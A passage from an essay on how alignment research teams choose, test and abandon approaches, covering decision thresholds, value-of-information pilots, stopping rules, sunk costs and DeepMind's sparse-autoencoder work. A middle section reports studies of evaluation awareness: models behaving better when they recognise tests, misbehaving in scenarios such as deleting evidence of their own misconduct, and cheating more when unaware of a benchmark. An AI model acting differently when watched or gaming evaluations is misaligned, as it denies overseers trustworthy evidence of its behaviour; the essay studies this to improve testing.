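| 1,000 units | 0.44% | 91% |
| 10,000 units | 0.044% | 99% |

Worley's argument is a good reason to be as severe as Clifford about evidence before relying on an approach, but a poor reason to require strong evidence before pursuing one. James's lightness of heart better suits the decision to pursue. Suppose a field has ten approaches, each with an independent 10% chance of being sound. There is a 65% chance that at least one of them is, but a field that required at least a 50% chance before pursuing an approach would never find out.

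The two decisions are still connected, because research supplies the methods that developers are tempted to trust. If the field pursued all ten approaches and its checks let through 5% of unsound ones, an average of about one sound method and nearly 0.5 unsound ones would pass. Only about 70% of the methods that passed would be sound, so a developer with a 91% threshold should not rely on any of them on that evidence alone.

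Such a developer protects everyone from the 1,000-unit loss, but that does not make A worth pursuing. If no available check could raise confidence in A above 91%, nobody would use it, and the team would have done better with B. A team considering A should therefore ask early what evidence would persuade a careful developer and whether anyone could produce it. If the developer is careless, the team also has to consider the harm that the team's results might lead to.

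The 91% threshold applies if a developer without a trusted method would wait. If the developer would instead deploy its system anyway, with a 30% chance that the system is aligned, it should rely on A if A gives the system more than a 30% chance of being aligned. If the developer is equally likely to wait or deploy, the threshold is about 60%. People who agree about A's merits may therefore disagree about whether to use it, because they disagree about what developers would do without it.

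A developer could easily abuse this argument to justify relying on a method with a 40% chance of working when the developer itself is refusing to wait. The lower threshold makes sense for someone who cannot affect the decision to deploy, but a company that can stop should use the 91% threshold.

### Committing without looking further

A team that has cleared the threshold for pursuing A may wonder how long to keep questioning the decision. In *Can it be Rational to have Faith?*, the philosopher Lara Buchak (2012) gives an account of when people can reasonably stop. In Buchak's sense, someone has faith in a claim if they take a risk on it and would rather commit now than see more evidence first. Taking a risk on a claim means choosing an act that is better than some alternative if the claim is true and worse if it is false.

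Faith in this sense differs from confidence. Buchak imagines Ann and Erin, who are both 90% sure that Dan can keep a secret. Ann tells him her secret. Erin asks someone else about him before telling him hers. Only Ann shows faith in Dan, though they start with the same evidence and both end up telling him. Ann could still gather evidence for other reasons. Similarly, a researcher with faith in AI debate might run experiments to improve it, but would not treat them as a test of whether to continue.

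One objection is that more evidence can only help. The statistician I. J. Good proved a version of this in 1967, showing that evidence is always worth having before a decision if the decision-maker maximises expected value, the evidence takes no time or effort to get, and some possible result would change the decision. Buchak therefore looks for cases where one of these conditions fails.

One such case is when no available result would change the decision. In Buchak's example, a risky act is worth 10 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and the alternative is worth 1 either way. The risky act is better if the claim is more than 10% likely to be true. Someone who is 90% confident in the claim would switch only after seeing a result more than 81 times as likely if the claim were false as if it were true, and few tests can produce a result that strong.

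The other case is when delay has a serious downside. In the extreme, the opportunity disappears while one is gathering evidence, as it would for a team with six weeks to answer a laboratory's offer. In less extreme cases, Buchak finds that committing immediately is more likely to be right if the downside of delay is large, if one is already confident, or if the evidence is likely to be misleading. Evidence is misleading here if it is bad news that leads someone to give up a true claim.

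A team considering A is in a very different position from Ann. It gives A a 10% chance of being sound, and its threshold is 6%. A result would take A below the threshold even if it were only about 1.7 times as likely when A is unsound as when A is sound. For a long shot like this, even weak evidence can change the right decision, so the team should keep looking for evidence unless that takes too long.

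#### Cautious people and free evidence

Buchak also thinks that expected value is too narrow a standard of rationality, because people may reasonably care more about the worst outcomes than the best ones. As *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran, 2026) summarises it, Buchak's theory replaces ordinary probabilities with decision weights that take account of the chance of getting something better. In a bet with two outcomes, a cautious person might square the probability of the better one. A's 10% then counts as 1%, which makes A worth 1 unit and B the better choice. This person would prefer A only if its chance of being sound were above about 24%.

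Such a person may refuse even free evidence. With Buchak's payoffs of 10, 1 and 0, someone who squares probabilities and is 90% confident in the claim values committing immediately at 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. Suppose a free test gives bad news about 4% of true claims and 95% of false ones. After bad news, this person would choose the safe alternative. They value taking the test and acting on the result at only about 7.7, because the test might lead them to abandon a true claim. Someone who maximised expected value would commit whatever the result, so would be indifferent to taking the test.

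Philosophers disagree about whether this is rational. According to Buchak's *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Richard Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs both argue that only people who maximise expected value are rational. Buchak denies this. In *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) argue that if Buchak's kind of caution is rational, avoiding evidence can even be a commendable way to form beliefs. One could equally take that as a reason to doubt that the caution is rational.

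This dispute mostly doesn't matter for alignment researchers. Buchak's result about free evidence applies to people who are already confident, and a cautious person who gives A a 10% chance would not choose A in the first place. The result is more relevant to developers who are confident in a method and tempted to skip a final check. But Buchak's examples suggest doing the check when the stakes are high, as they are when deploying a powerful AI system. Buchak notes that someone might have faith that their car will start when they only need to get to work, yet check the engine or arrange another car when they have to take an organ to a hospital for a transplant.

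### Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

Suppose the team hears about approach D, which has a one-in-a-million chance of being worth 100 million units. D's expected value is 100 units, ten times A's. Under the rule it has been using, the team should drop everything and work on D.

The best-known argument of this kind is Pascal's wager, which James retells in *The Will to Believe*. Pascal argues that we cannot know by reason whether God exists, but that we should bet on God even if the chance of winning is minute, because we would risk only a finite loss for the chance of eternal happiness.

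Such bets are harder to reject than they may seem. Most people who follow expected value would give up a sure 6 units for a 10% chance of 100. They would presumably also swap that for a 1% chance of 2,000, and then for a 0.1% chance of 40,000. Each swap makes success ten times less likely and the prize twenty times larger. After three more swaps, they have a one-in-a-million chance of 320 million units. Anyone who rejects the last bet has to refuse one of the swaps, and none of them looks very different from the one before.

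James objects that Pascal's wager persuades only people who already half believe. He imagines someone claiming to be the Mahdi, a redeemer expected by many Muslims, who offers infinite happiness to anyone who accepts him. The same reasoning would have no effect on James's audience. This explains why such arguments fail to persuade people, but it doesn't settle whether they should. James's example suggests a better objection, that the same calculation supports incompatible bets. As soon as the team agrees to work on D, someone can propose approach E, with the same chance of success and twice the payoff.

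D might also do harm. If it has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster worth −100 million units, its expected value is zero. To know that D is better than B, the team would have to know that D's chance of success exceeds its chance of disaster by at least six in a hundred million. No one can estimate the effects of a research programme that precisely.

The usual defence of expected value, that it works out on average over many gambles, is also weak here. Even if 1,000 researchers each take a different gamble like D, there is a 99.9% chance that they will all fail.

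Some people would ignore any probability below a cut-off, such as one in 10,000. This can go badly when many people face the same choice. If 20,000 researchers each had an independent one-in-20,000 chance of finding a solution, there would be about a 63% chance of at least one success if they all tried, but under this rule none would try. Squaring probabilities, as the cautious person did, makes D worth 0.0001 units, but a promoter could offset this by promising a much larger payoff.

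The strongest reply for alignment is that most approaches have the same goal. If both A and D would prevent the same catastrophe, D's success cannot be worth a million times as much as A's. The choice then depends on how much each would lower the chance of catastrophe, and A would lower it far more. Vast benefits matter more when someone is choosing between alignment and unrelated work, such as a job that helps a few hundred people. In that case, the argument for alignment is stronger if it relies on a chance of one in a hundred than on one in a billion.

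### When the probability is a guess

Nobody can measure A's 10%, and a researcher might say only that it is between 2% and 18%. For an irrevocable commitment, only the average matters. If 2% and 18% are equally likely, A is worth 10 units, as before. If the team can learn more, the width of the range also matters, because the low end is below the 6% threshold and the high end is well above it.

Starting with the threshold is usually easier. People find it hard to say whether an approach has an 8% or a 12% chance, but may be able to agree that it has more than a 6% chance. With very small probabilities, even agreeing on whether an approach passes the threshold is difficult. The one-in-a-million estimate for D might come from someone who is 99% sure that D is impossible and gives it a one-in-10,000 chance if it is possible. That person could just as easily have been 99.9% sure, which would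 make D worth a tenth as much.

Teams should also expect their estimate for their favourite approach to be too high. Worley describes the optimiser's curse, in which people who choose the option with the highest estimated value are disappointed more often than not, even if their estimates are unbiased on average. This happens because the chosen option is more likely than the others to have been overestimated. A team that has compared ten speculative approaches should therefore lower its estimate for the winner, and lower it further if the estimate rests on little evidence. Worley warns that no one can calculate the exact correction, since that would require knowing how the errors are distributed.

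Breaking a guess into steps makes it easier to check. Suppose an approach will help only if its main idea is right (20%), the team finishes in time (50%), developers adopt the method (50%), and nobody else would have solved the problem anyway (40%). If each figure assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, multiplying them gives a 2% chance that the approach will help. A colleague who had guessed 10% can now say which figure looks wrong. Listing the steps can also show how to improve the approach. If the team can build its idea into a method that developers already use, the adoption step may disappear, which would double the chance to 4%. Worley similarly recommends simpler methods because each extra assumption is another way to fail.

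A team should write down its threshold before the results arrive, along with the losses and gains the threshold is based on. Rudner warned that scientists who ignore these judgements still make them, but haphazardly. Uygun Tunç and Tunç, who disagree with Rudner about much else, also think that fixing a threshold in advance is an easy way to make it less arbitrary. A team that waits for the results will be tempted to choose a threshold that its favoured approach has already passed.

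## Testing an approach and reading its failures

Once a team has written down its threshold, it can look for evidence that would move its estimate across that threshold. The value of information is how much the team can expect a piece of evidence to improve its decision. Even interesting evidence has no value in this sense if the team would do the same thing whatever it learned.

### When information is free

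I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, and Buchak looked for cases his theorem doesn't cover. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds earlier versions of Good's idea in an unpublished note by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

Let u(a, h) be the value of doing a if hypothesis h is true, and let e be a possible result of the test.

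Value without the test = max over a of Σ P(h) u(a, h)

Value with the test = Σ P(e) × [max over a of Σ P(h | e) u(a, h)]

Good showed that the second quantity is at least as large as the first. Someone who sees the result can pick the best action for each possible result instead of one action for all of them. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* compares this to a country that lets each state have the tax system that produces the most income there. The national total can't be lower than under a single system. The two quantities are equal only if the same action is best after every result.

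The theorem also requires the decision-maker to revise probabilities by Bayes' rule. A test that means giving up an opportunity does not count as free, and running the test must not change the facts that determine whether an action succeeds. Even then, the theorem is only about averages, so a particular free test can still mislead, just as a free tip on a horse race can.

Ahmed and Salow think the theorem can fail even when looking is free. They imagine a clock with one hand and 60 unmarked positions. At a glance, you can tell where the hand is to within one position on either side. For 60 cents you can buy a bet that pays $1 if the position is odd, or one that pays $1 if it is even. Before looking, you would buy neither. If the hand is at 53, you can only narrow it down to 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so you buy the bet on even and lose. The same happens at every position, so you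 are better off not looking.

The example works only if you can't tell exactly what evidence the glance gave you, since otherwise you could work out that the hand was at 53. Some philosophers think you can always tell what your evidence is. Few experiments have this problem, but a team can reduce the risk by deciding beforehand which observations count as which result.

A researcher might instead say only that A's chance of being sound is between 2% and 18%, without settling on an average. *Can free evidence be bad?* argues that Good's theorem does not extend to people with such imprecise probabilities, at least under the plausible existing theories of how they should decide.

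### A three-month pilot

Research tests usually take time. Suppose the team with 24 months can begin with a three-month pilot of A. The pilot counts as work on A, so the team loses no time if it goes on to finish A. If it drops A, those three months yield nothing. A sound approach passes the pilot 90% of the time, and an unsound one 20%.

A has a 10% chance of being sound, so it has a 9% chance of being sound and passing, and an 18% chance of being unsound and passing. After a pass, the chance that A is sound is 9 ÷ 27, or 33%. After a failure, that chance is 1 ÷ 73, or about 1.4%.

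| Result | Chance of this result | Chance that A is sound | Best choice | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 27% | 33% | Finish A | 33.3 |
| Fail | 73% | 1.4% | Do B for 21 months | 5.25 |

Expected value of the plan = 0.27 × 33.3 + 0.73 × 5.25 = 12.83

Without the test, the team would choose A and expect 10 units, so the information is worth 2.83 units. A perfectly accurate pilot would be worth 4.73 units.

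The team was already going to choose A, so a pilot helps only if it fails and the team switches to B. A team that would continue with A even after a failed pilot gains nothing by running one.

A weak pilot can be worthless even to a team willing to act on its result. If sound approaches passed 60% of the time and unsound ones 40%, a failure would lower the chance that A is sound only to 6.9%. Finishing A would then be worth 6.9 units, still more than the 5.25 from B, so the team would finish A whatever the result.

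The pilot would also be worth running if it delayed work on A. If its three months did not count as work on A, a pass would leave the team only 21 months for A, and the plan would be worth 11.7 units. A pilot of this kind is worth running if it takes less than about six months.

At this stage, missing a sound approach matters more than passing an unsound one. Raising the pass rate for sound approaches from 90% to 95% adds about as much value as cutting the pass rate for unsound ones from 20% to 10%. Passing an unsound approach matters more when a developer is deciding whether to rely on A, since misplaced reliance might lose 1,000 units. After one pass, A is still twice as likely to be unsound as sound. Three passes in total, on independent tests of this quality, would raise the probability that A is sound to 91%, which is about the threshold for relying on it in the earlier example.

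### Which part to test first

A pilot usually has several parts, and the team has to decide what order to do them in. In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt recommends starting with whatever reduces uncertainty fastest. Steinhardt had made little progress for over a year before adopting this method, and afterwards completed a project every four months on average. This is one person's experience, and Steinhardt made other changes at the same time.

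A high chance of failure is a reason to do a task early. People who start with the easiest part, as most are tempted to, may have to throw that work away if the hardest part proves impossible. But a task can also seem hard because it takes a long time, which is a reason to leave it until later, so the hardest part isn't always the right place to start.

Steinhardt gives two ways to combine these, using a project with two tasks that both have to succeed. The first task takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, and the second takes four hours and has a 40% chance.

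One way to decide which task to do first is to calculate how much time an early failure would save. If you start with the half-hour task, there is a 10% chance that it fails and saves you four hours, an average saving of 24 minutes. If you start with the four-hour task, there is a 60% chance that it fails and saves you half an hour, an average saving of 18 minutes. So the half-hour task should come first.

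The other way is to calculate a failure rate for each task from its chance of success, p, and the time it takes, T:

Failure rate = −ln(p) ÷ T

The short task has a rate of 0.211 per hour and the long one 0.229. The task with the higher rate should come first, so this method puts the long task first.

The methods give different answers because they make different assumptions about when you discover a failure. The first assumes you find out only at the end of a task. The second assumes a failure can appear at any moment, so a long task that is likely to fail will probably do so well before the four hours are up. Steinhardt expects both assumptions to be somewhat wrong in practice.

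If the tasks are independent, you can apply the first method by sorting them by (1 − p) ÷ T. Steinhardt thought the method became impractical with many tasks because you would have to compare every possible order, but sorting avoids this. When success is likely, this ratio is almost the same as the failure rate, since 1 − 0.9 is 0.1 and −ln(0.9) is 0.105. For the four-hour task, the two figures are 0.6 and 0.916, so the methods rank it differently.

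Little depends on the choice in this example. The better order saves six minutes on average under the first assumption and less than two under the second. The order matters much more when a task is both quick and doubtful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pilot of an oversight method has three parts:

| Task | Time | Chance of success | Failure rate per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the method has any effect on a small model | 1 month | 40% | 0.92 |
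| Train people to judge the model's answers | 2 months | 80% | 0.11 |
| Build software to run it on a large model | 3 months | 95% | 0.02 |

If the team does the tasks in the table from top to bottom and stops at the first failure, it will spend 2.8 months on average, assuming it discovers a failure only at the end of a task. In reverse order, it will spend 5.7 months on average. The chance that all three parts succeed is 30% in either order.

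Nobody knows these probabilities precisely. Steinhardt groups tasks roughly by how likely they are to succeed, and finds that people can get better at estimating how long tasks take within a few weeks by writing down each estimate and then the actual time.

### Learning about a task without finishing it

Sometimes the most doubtful part of a project can't come first. For instance, a team may need a large set of examples before it can train a model, even though it is much less sure that the training will work. Steinhardt suggests quickly checking whether each part is feasible before completing any of them, which he calls de-risking. The team could download a few thousand examples and read some to check whether they have the properties it needs.

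A ceiling is how much a method could achieve if one part of it were perfect. To find it, researchers replace a part that is hard to build with a version that cheats, perhaps by looking up the right answers. A baseline is what a simple existing method achieves. Suppose a team is considering training AI debaters to help people judge an AI's answers. The judges are right 70% of the time without help, and 74% when an expert who knows the answer advises them honestly. If debate can't help the judges more than the expert did, it can add at most four percentage points, and the team has learned this without training any debaters.

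Cheating on a part is less useful when that part is the main source of doubt. If the team mostly doubts whether AI debaters will be honest, replacing them with honest experts won't resolve that doubt.

In theoretical work, looking for a counterexample can serve the same purpose as a quick experiment. Before trying to prove a theorem about agents, a researcher might run simulations or look for a small case where the claim is false. A counterexample to one step of the intended proof also rules out any other proof that relies on that step.

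Deciding when to build tools is harder. Good software speeds up later experiments, but a team that builds it early may not yet know what those experiments will require.

### Ruling an idea out

Steinhardt points out that a failed experiment may have tested only one of a thousand versions of an idea, yet people tend to conclude that the idea doesn't work. A method with three steps and ten ways to do each has 1,000 possible versions. If the team can test each step separately, it needs at most 30 trials, but the steps of a research project often depend on one another.

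Researchers can't try everything, so they need reasons that eliminate many versions at once. Steinhardt once spent months on several approaches to a problem before realising that they were all failing for the same reason, which he could have seen from the data after a couple of weeks. He concluded that researchers should ask why each attempt failed. If the cause would affect every version of an approach, the team can rule the approach out. Otherwise, the team knows which other versions to try.

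Feeling "less motivated after trying a few things" does not rule out an approach, though Steinhardt treats pessimism as a good reason to try to prove that the approach can't work. If the proof attempt fails, he often becomes more optimistic.

An argument might show that AI debate can't work on a certain class of questions because a dishonest debater can always hide an error where the judge won't look. A poor score from one group of judges is much weaker evidence against debate. An alignment team should record which kind of evidence it has, because a colleague who later reads only that "debate failed" will assume the stronger kind.

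Few alignment ideas fail in a way that lets anyone prove them impossible, so a team with a deadline can't insist on a proof before abandoning A. It can stop because A's chance of success has fallen below the threshold, and give that as its reason without claiming that A is impossible.

### A budget for risk

The alignment researcher Leo Gao thinks of a project as having a risk budget, which is the chance of failure the researcher is willing to accept. It might be only 10% for modest work and 90% for something very ambitious. A project may fail because the idea is wrong, but also because the code is too difficult to write, runs too slowly, or develops a problem that someone more skilled could have fixed. Gao argues that good researchers remove as many of the avoidable risks as they can, so they can use the whole budget on the important bets.

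A alone uses up a 90% budget. Suppose the team also has to write the code, make it fast enough and fix whatever goes wrong, with an 80% chance of succeeding at each. Its chance of succeeding at all three is only 51%, which cuts A's chance of success from 10% to 5.1%, below the 6% threshold for committing to A irrevocably. With a 95% chance of succeeding at each, A's chance of success is 8.6% and the commitment still makes sense.

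The same approach can therefore be a good bet for skilled engineers but a bad one for a team that would be learning as it went. The less skilled team could work with someone who has already built similar systems. Gao adds that delegating is also risky unless that person has a clear track record or the team knows enough to judge them.

### When the model recognises the test

The pilot calculation assumed that the team knows how often unsound approaches pass. That rate may be far higher than the team thinks if models behave differently when they detect a test, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness.

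The best-known case is Claude Sonnet 4.5, released by Anthropic in 2025. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, Anthropic's report on testing the model, describes 100 scenarios that gave it a chance to act unethically, such as by deleting evidence of its own misconduct while nobody was recording its actions. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, had misbehaved in about 11% of them, while Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none. Zero failures in 100 trials would normally be good evidence that the failure rate in such scenarios was below about 3%, but in more than 80% of them Sonnet 4.5 also said that it might be in a test.

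Anthropic's researchers looked for patterns of activity inside the model that seemed to represent this suspicion. They found one by comparing the model's activity after it read that it was being tested with its activity after it read that it was talking to a user. They then suppressed these patterns one at a time and ran the scenarios again. The model mentioned tests less often, and suppressing some patterns made it start to misbehave, in at most 8–9% of scenarios. Suppressing ten random patterns of the same strength produced no misbehaviour.

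The often-quoted rise from 0% to roughly 8% does not give the model's true rate of misalignment. The 8% comes from suppressing the patterns with the largest effect, and most of the others gave between 0% and 5%. Suppressing a pattern may also have damaged the model's reasoning. In a set of scenarios about financial crime, the rate stayed at zero, and in one about sabotaging research it rose only to a few percent. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognised the tests, but that it also really was better than an earlier version. No one could have worked out from the original 0% how much of the improvement was real.

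Suppose the model recognises the three-month pilot half the time, and always passes when it does. Sound approaches then pass 95% of the time and unsound ones 60%. A pass raises A's chance of being sound to 15% instead of 33%, but a failure still lowers it to 1.4%. The information is worth 1.42 units, half as much as before. If models behave better when they recognise a test, a failure is still reliable evidence, so a team gains more from searching hard for failures than from collecting passes.

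Models don't always behave better in tests, however. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study that compared how well six OpenAI models respected warnings in a test and in similar real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Their success depended on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded 61% of the time when they guessed correctly, but only 23% of the time when they thought it was a test of resisting malicious instructions, which would have meant ignoring the warnings. The researchers matched the tests to real cases only approximately, but the study shows that a failed test can mislead too.

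Other evidence on how much it matters whether models recognise a test is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. Anthropic reported only modest effects on the behaviour of a later model, Sonnet 5. But in a November 2026 LessWrong post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice reported that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on one task 34% of the time, and only 7% when an added line said that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line had barely changed the previous version's rate, from 57% to 53%. The author calls the result very tentative, but it suggests that a test that worked on one model may not work on the next.

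According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it recognised the tests. Developers need to report how recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, as well as how often it happens. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic found signs of test awareness influencing a choice in 43% of its audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 but said little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

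A team running a pilot can measure this by running the same scenarios with and without a line identifying them as a test, and by comparing the results with records of real use if it has them. If the model's behaviour changes a lot, the team should not rely on the pass rates it assumed when planning the pilot.

### A bad approach or a hard problem?

Even a fair test can leave the team unsure why an approach failed. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) analyses a person looking for a breakthrough who can invent new approaches at a fixed cost. Each approach is either flawed, in which case it never succeeds, or valid, in which case it eventually succeeds but takes longer if the problem is hard. The person doesn't know which approaches are valid or how hard the problem is, so a year without success might mean a flawed approach or a hard problem.

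If the difficulty were known, the best plan would be to work on each approach for the same length of time, then replace it with a new one and never return to it. Wu proves that when the difficulty is unknown, the best plan is to alternate between new approaches and old ones. The person works on the first approach for a while, gives a second one the same amount of time, then returns to both before starting a third. Each time the person adds an approach, they spend more time on all of them before adding another.

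Suppose A has passed its pilot and is 33% likely to be sound. The problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. If A is sound, it succeeds at a rate of 0.1 a month on an easy problem and 0.02 a month on a hard one. The chance that a sound A produces nothing in 12 months is then

Easy: e^(−0.1 × 12) = 0.30

Hard: e^(−0.02 × 12) = 0.79

An unsound A certainly produces nothing. Bayes' rule gives

P(sound | no success) = ⅓ × (0.30 + 0.79)/2 ÷ [⅔ + ⅓ × (0.30 + 0.79)/2] = 21%

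The chance that the problem is hard rises from 50% to 55%. A's chance of being sound would have dropped to 13% if the team had known that the problem was easy, but only to 28% if it had known that the problem was hard, because a sound approach to a hard problem can be expected to go a year without results.

Now suppose the team spends another 12 months on a new approach, G, that began with the same prospects, and G also fails. The chance that the problem is hard rises further, to 59%. A's chance of being sound also rises, from 21.4% to 22.1%, although nobody has worked on A during that year. This is because G's failure makes it more likely that A failed because the problem is hard, not because A is unsound.

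A harder problem also means slower progress, so A's chance of success in the next month falls slightly, from 0.90% to 0.87%. But a completely new approach's chance falls more, from 1.87% a month to 1.75%. A new approach is still twice as likely to succeed as A, so the team should go back to A only if starting something new takes a lot of time or money. If the team has 12 months left, A has a 7% chance of success. A new approach has a 14% chance if the team can start at once, but about 7% if finding one and setting it up takes seven months.

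When a team abandons an approach, it should keep the code and notes and write down how much effort it put in. That record is most useful if other approaches then fail as well.

Wu's model leaves out several things that matter in alignment. Success in the model is unmistakable, whereas an unsound alignment method can look like a success. Effort also has no downside, and the person has no other problem to work on, so the model can help a team choose which approach to try next but not when to leave the problem for something like B. The person never stops inventing approaches if hard problems are always solvable, and if they are impossible, the person eventually stops inventing approaches but keeps working on the old ones, which a team with an alternative should not do.

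### Deciding in advance when to stop

Adding B to the example gives the team a rule for stopping. Suppose a breakthrough on A is worth 100 units whenever it comes, and B still yields 0.25 units a month. The team should switch from A to B when another month on A has less than a 0.25% chance of success. With A at 33% and the difficulty unknown, that happens after about 39 months. A team that knew the problem was easy would switch after 30 months, and a team that knew it was hard would switch after 63, because it would learn less from each month without a breakthrough. A team with only 24 months should stay with A throughout, since all of these dates come later.

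If the breakthrough were worth only 20 units, the team should leave after about seven months, and a team that knew the problem was hard should never start. So a team can't copy another team's stopping date, even for the same approach, if the two teams disagree about how much success would be worth.

Most teams won't trust their numbers enough to calculate a stopping date, but they can still agree on one. A usable rule specifies what result the team needs, by when, and who will decide whether the team achieved it. For example, a team might stop work on debate unless, by the end of month 3, judges who see a debate are at least five percentage points more accurate on 500 new questions than judges who don't. "Stop if progress is disappointing" is too vague, because the people applying it will be hoping to continue.

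The rule should also cover tests that go wrong. Software breaks and judges fail to turn up, so the team may have a good reason to run the pilot again. But if it allows three attempts and accepts a pass on any of them, an unsound approach will pass 49% of the time instead of 20%, assuming the attempts are independent. A pass then raises A's chance only to 19%. If the first two attempts were valid failures and the third was a pass, A's chance is below 1%. The team should therefore decide whether each attempt was valid before seeing its result, and count every valid one.

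Short time limits suit exploratory work. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which uses measurable proxy tasks to check its progress, tries to find out within two weeks whether a direction is working. If an exploration has not yet produced anything testable, the team recommends extending it only once, with a new limit, and preferably after talking to someone outside the project. The team accepts that slower research needs longer limits. An approach like agent foundations may have nothing to measure after two weeks, but its researchers could still name a conjecture they expect to prove or refute within six months.

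New information can justify breaking a rule. If a cheaper method of training debaters appears in month 2, the team should reconsider its month-3 deadline. The team can ask whether it would have set a different rule had it known this at the start. It should be suspicious of any reason for an extension that it discovers only after failing.

Funders affect these decisions too. Wu also studies an investor who pays an entrepreneur to solve a problem but can't see which approaches the entrepreneur is trying. The entrepreneur does all the work of coming up with new approaches but receives only part of the reward, and so spends too long on each one. In some cases the investor does best with a contract that tolerates early failure, or even rewards it. Alignment grants work differently from equity in a company, but a researcher who expects to lose a grant by admitting that A has failed has a similar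 reason to keep going. A funder could promise to let a team that stops on schedule spend the rest of the money on something else.

### Sunk costs

A sunk cost is time or money that nobody can get back. It should not count in favour of continuing, since it is gone whichever way the team decides. If A fails the pilot, the team has lost three months and only has to decide how to use the other 21. Those months are worth 5.25 units on B and about 1.4 on A.

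Past work matters if it reduces the work that remains. Suppose the team is in month 18 and thinks A has only a 2% chance of being sound. Finishing A takes six more months and is worth 2 units on average, while six months on B are worth 1.5. The team should finish A, although it would have been foolish to start A at the same odds, when the full 24 months on B were worth 6 units. The chance of being sound that A needs to be the better choice has dropped from 6% to 1.5% because three quarters of the work is done.

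A good test for sunk costs is whether someone who inherited the project in its present state, with no reputation invested in it, would carry on. In month 18 that person would finish A at 2%, but not at 1%. People sometimes ask instead whether they would start the project today, which is misleading if it means starting from nothing.

The calculation also depends on a realistic estimate of the remaining work. If A still needs six months in month 18, and six more in month 24, the team was not three quarters of the way through at month 18. A team that has missed its own deadlines should use that record to correct its next estimate. If finishing A actually takes 12 months and the team has that long, the alternative is worth 3 units, and a 2% chance is no longer enough.

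## Three alignment bets and how they ended

Real teams have to decide what to pursue, and when to stop, without the known odds of an invented example. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, MIRI and OpenAI's Superalignment team each made a large commitment to an unproven approach, and none of them finished what it set out to do. It is fairer to judge them by what they could have known at the time than with hindsight.

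### What DeepMind hoped for

A neural network represents information as lists of numbers called activations, many of which come from units called neurons. Researchers once hoped to understand a network by finding what each neuron responded to, but many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known such neuron, in an image model called InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, called superposition, was that a network representing more concepts than it has neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. This would work because those concepts rarely come up together.

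A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to undo this packing. It describes each activation using a few features from a large dictionary, then tries to rebuild the original activation from those features alone. Training minimises

Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

Here x is the original activation, x̂ is the rebuilt one, and λ sets the penalty for each extra feature. Some of DeepMind's SAEs had about 131,000 features for activations of 3,584 numbers.

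Researchers hoped each feature would stand for one concept a person could recognise. They could then read any activation in a model, and perhaps see whether the model was planning to deceive someone. The early evidence was promising but thin. In October 2023 Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which applied an SAE to a small, one-layer language model. The features were mostly easy to interpret, while the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In April 2024 Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to do more basic science on SAEs and to scale them to larger models.

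This was a reasonable bet because an SAE that worked as hoped would have made almost every other interpretability project easier. It took time the team could have spent on simpler tools and specific safety problems.

### What the 2024 measures left out

The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged them mainly by the two terms in the formula. An SAE was better if it reconstructed activations more accurately with the same number of active features. The team made progress by this standard and also showed that SAEs still worked on much larger models.

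But nobody knew how accurate an SAE had to be before it was useful. The team admits in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that perfect accuracy was highly unrealistic and that it was unclear what a smaller error meant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* also warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about.

Researchers also measured how easy the features were to interpret. An AI would write a description of a feature, and researchers would score how well the description predicted when the feature was active. They usually averaged the scores over all the features. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, in the DeepMind team's March 2025 report of negative results, describe how this average could be misleading. Suppose nearly all of an SAE's features stand for particular pairs of words, while a few unreadable features account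 for most of the reconstruction of activations. The average would be excellent, but the SAE would explain very little. The team recommends giving more weight to features that are active more often.

The team now thinks it made "significant tactical errors" and would have progressed much faster with proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks where success should count as progress toward the real goal. The team tests a proxy by asking whether success on it would make them believe they were closer to that goal. Lower reconstruction error failed this test. The team felt that in the six months after Anthropic's paper it had learned little about whether SAEs could make any activation readable.

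Proxy tasks can mislead too, especially if people optimise for them. For example, a lie detector might do very well on a benchmark by flagging when a model writes "I should lie now", but still miss a model that deceives more carefully. The team therefore advises researchers to keep asking how a method could succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal.

### A test on harmful requests

The team reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to achieve something ambitious, they should already make something new possible. It looked for a task that mattered to people outside interpretability and on which SAEs might have an advantage, and chose detecting harmful intent in chatbot requests, including those that use a jailbreak (text designed to get around a model's safety training).

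The usual tool for this is a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers learn the weights from labelled examples. The team expected linear probes to do well on familiar kinds of request but to rely partly on accidental patterns that would not hold for unfamiliar ones. A probe limited to a few SAE features, each representing a clear concept such as violence, seemed less likely to rely on such patterns.

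The team trained its probes on 4,046 prompts, then tested them on 1,014 similar prompts and on 3,850 that came from different sources and used different disguises. Some prompts only looked harmful. In training, for instance, some quoted a harmful request but asked only how many words it had. Some of the 3,850 prompts instead asked for synonyms of the request's key words.

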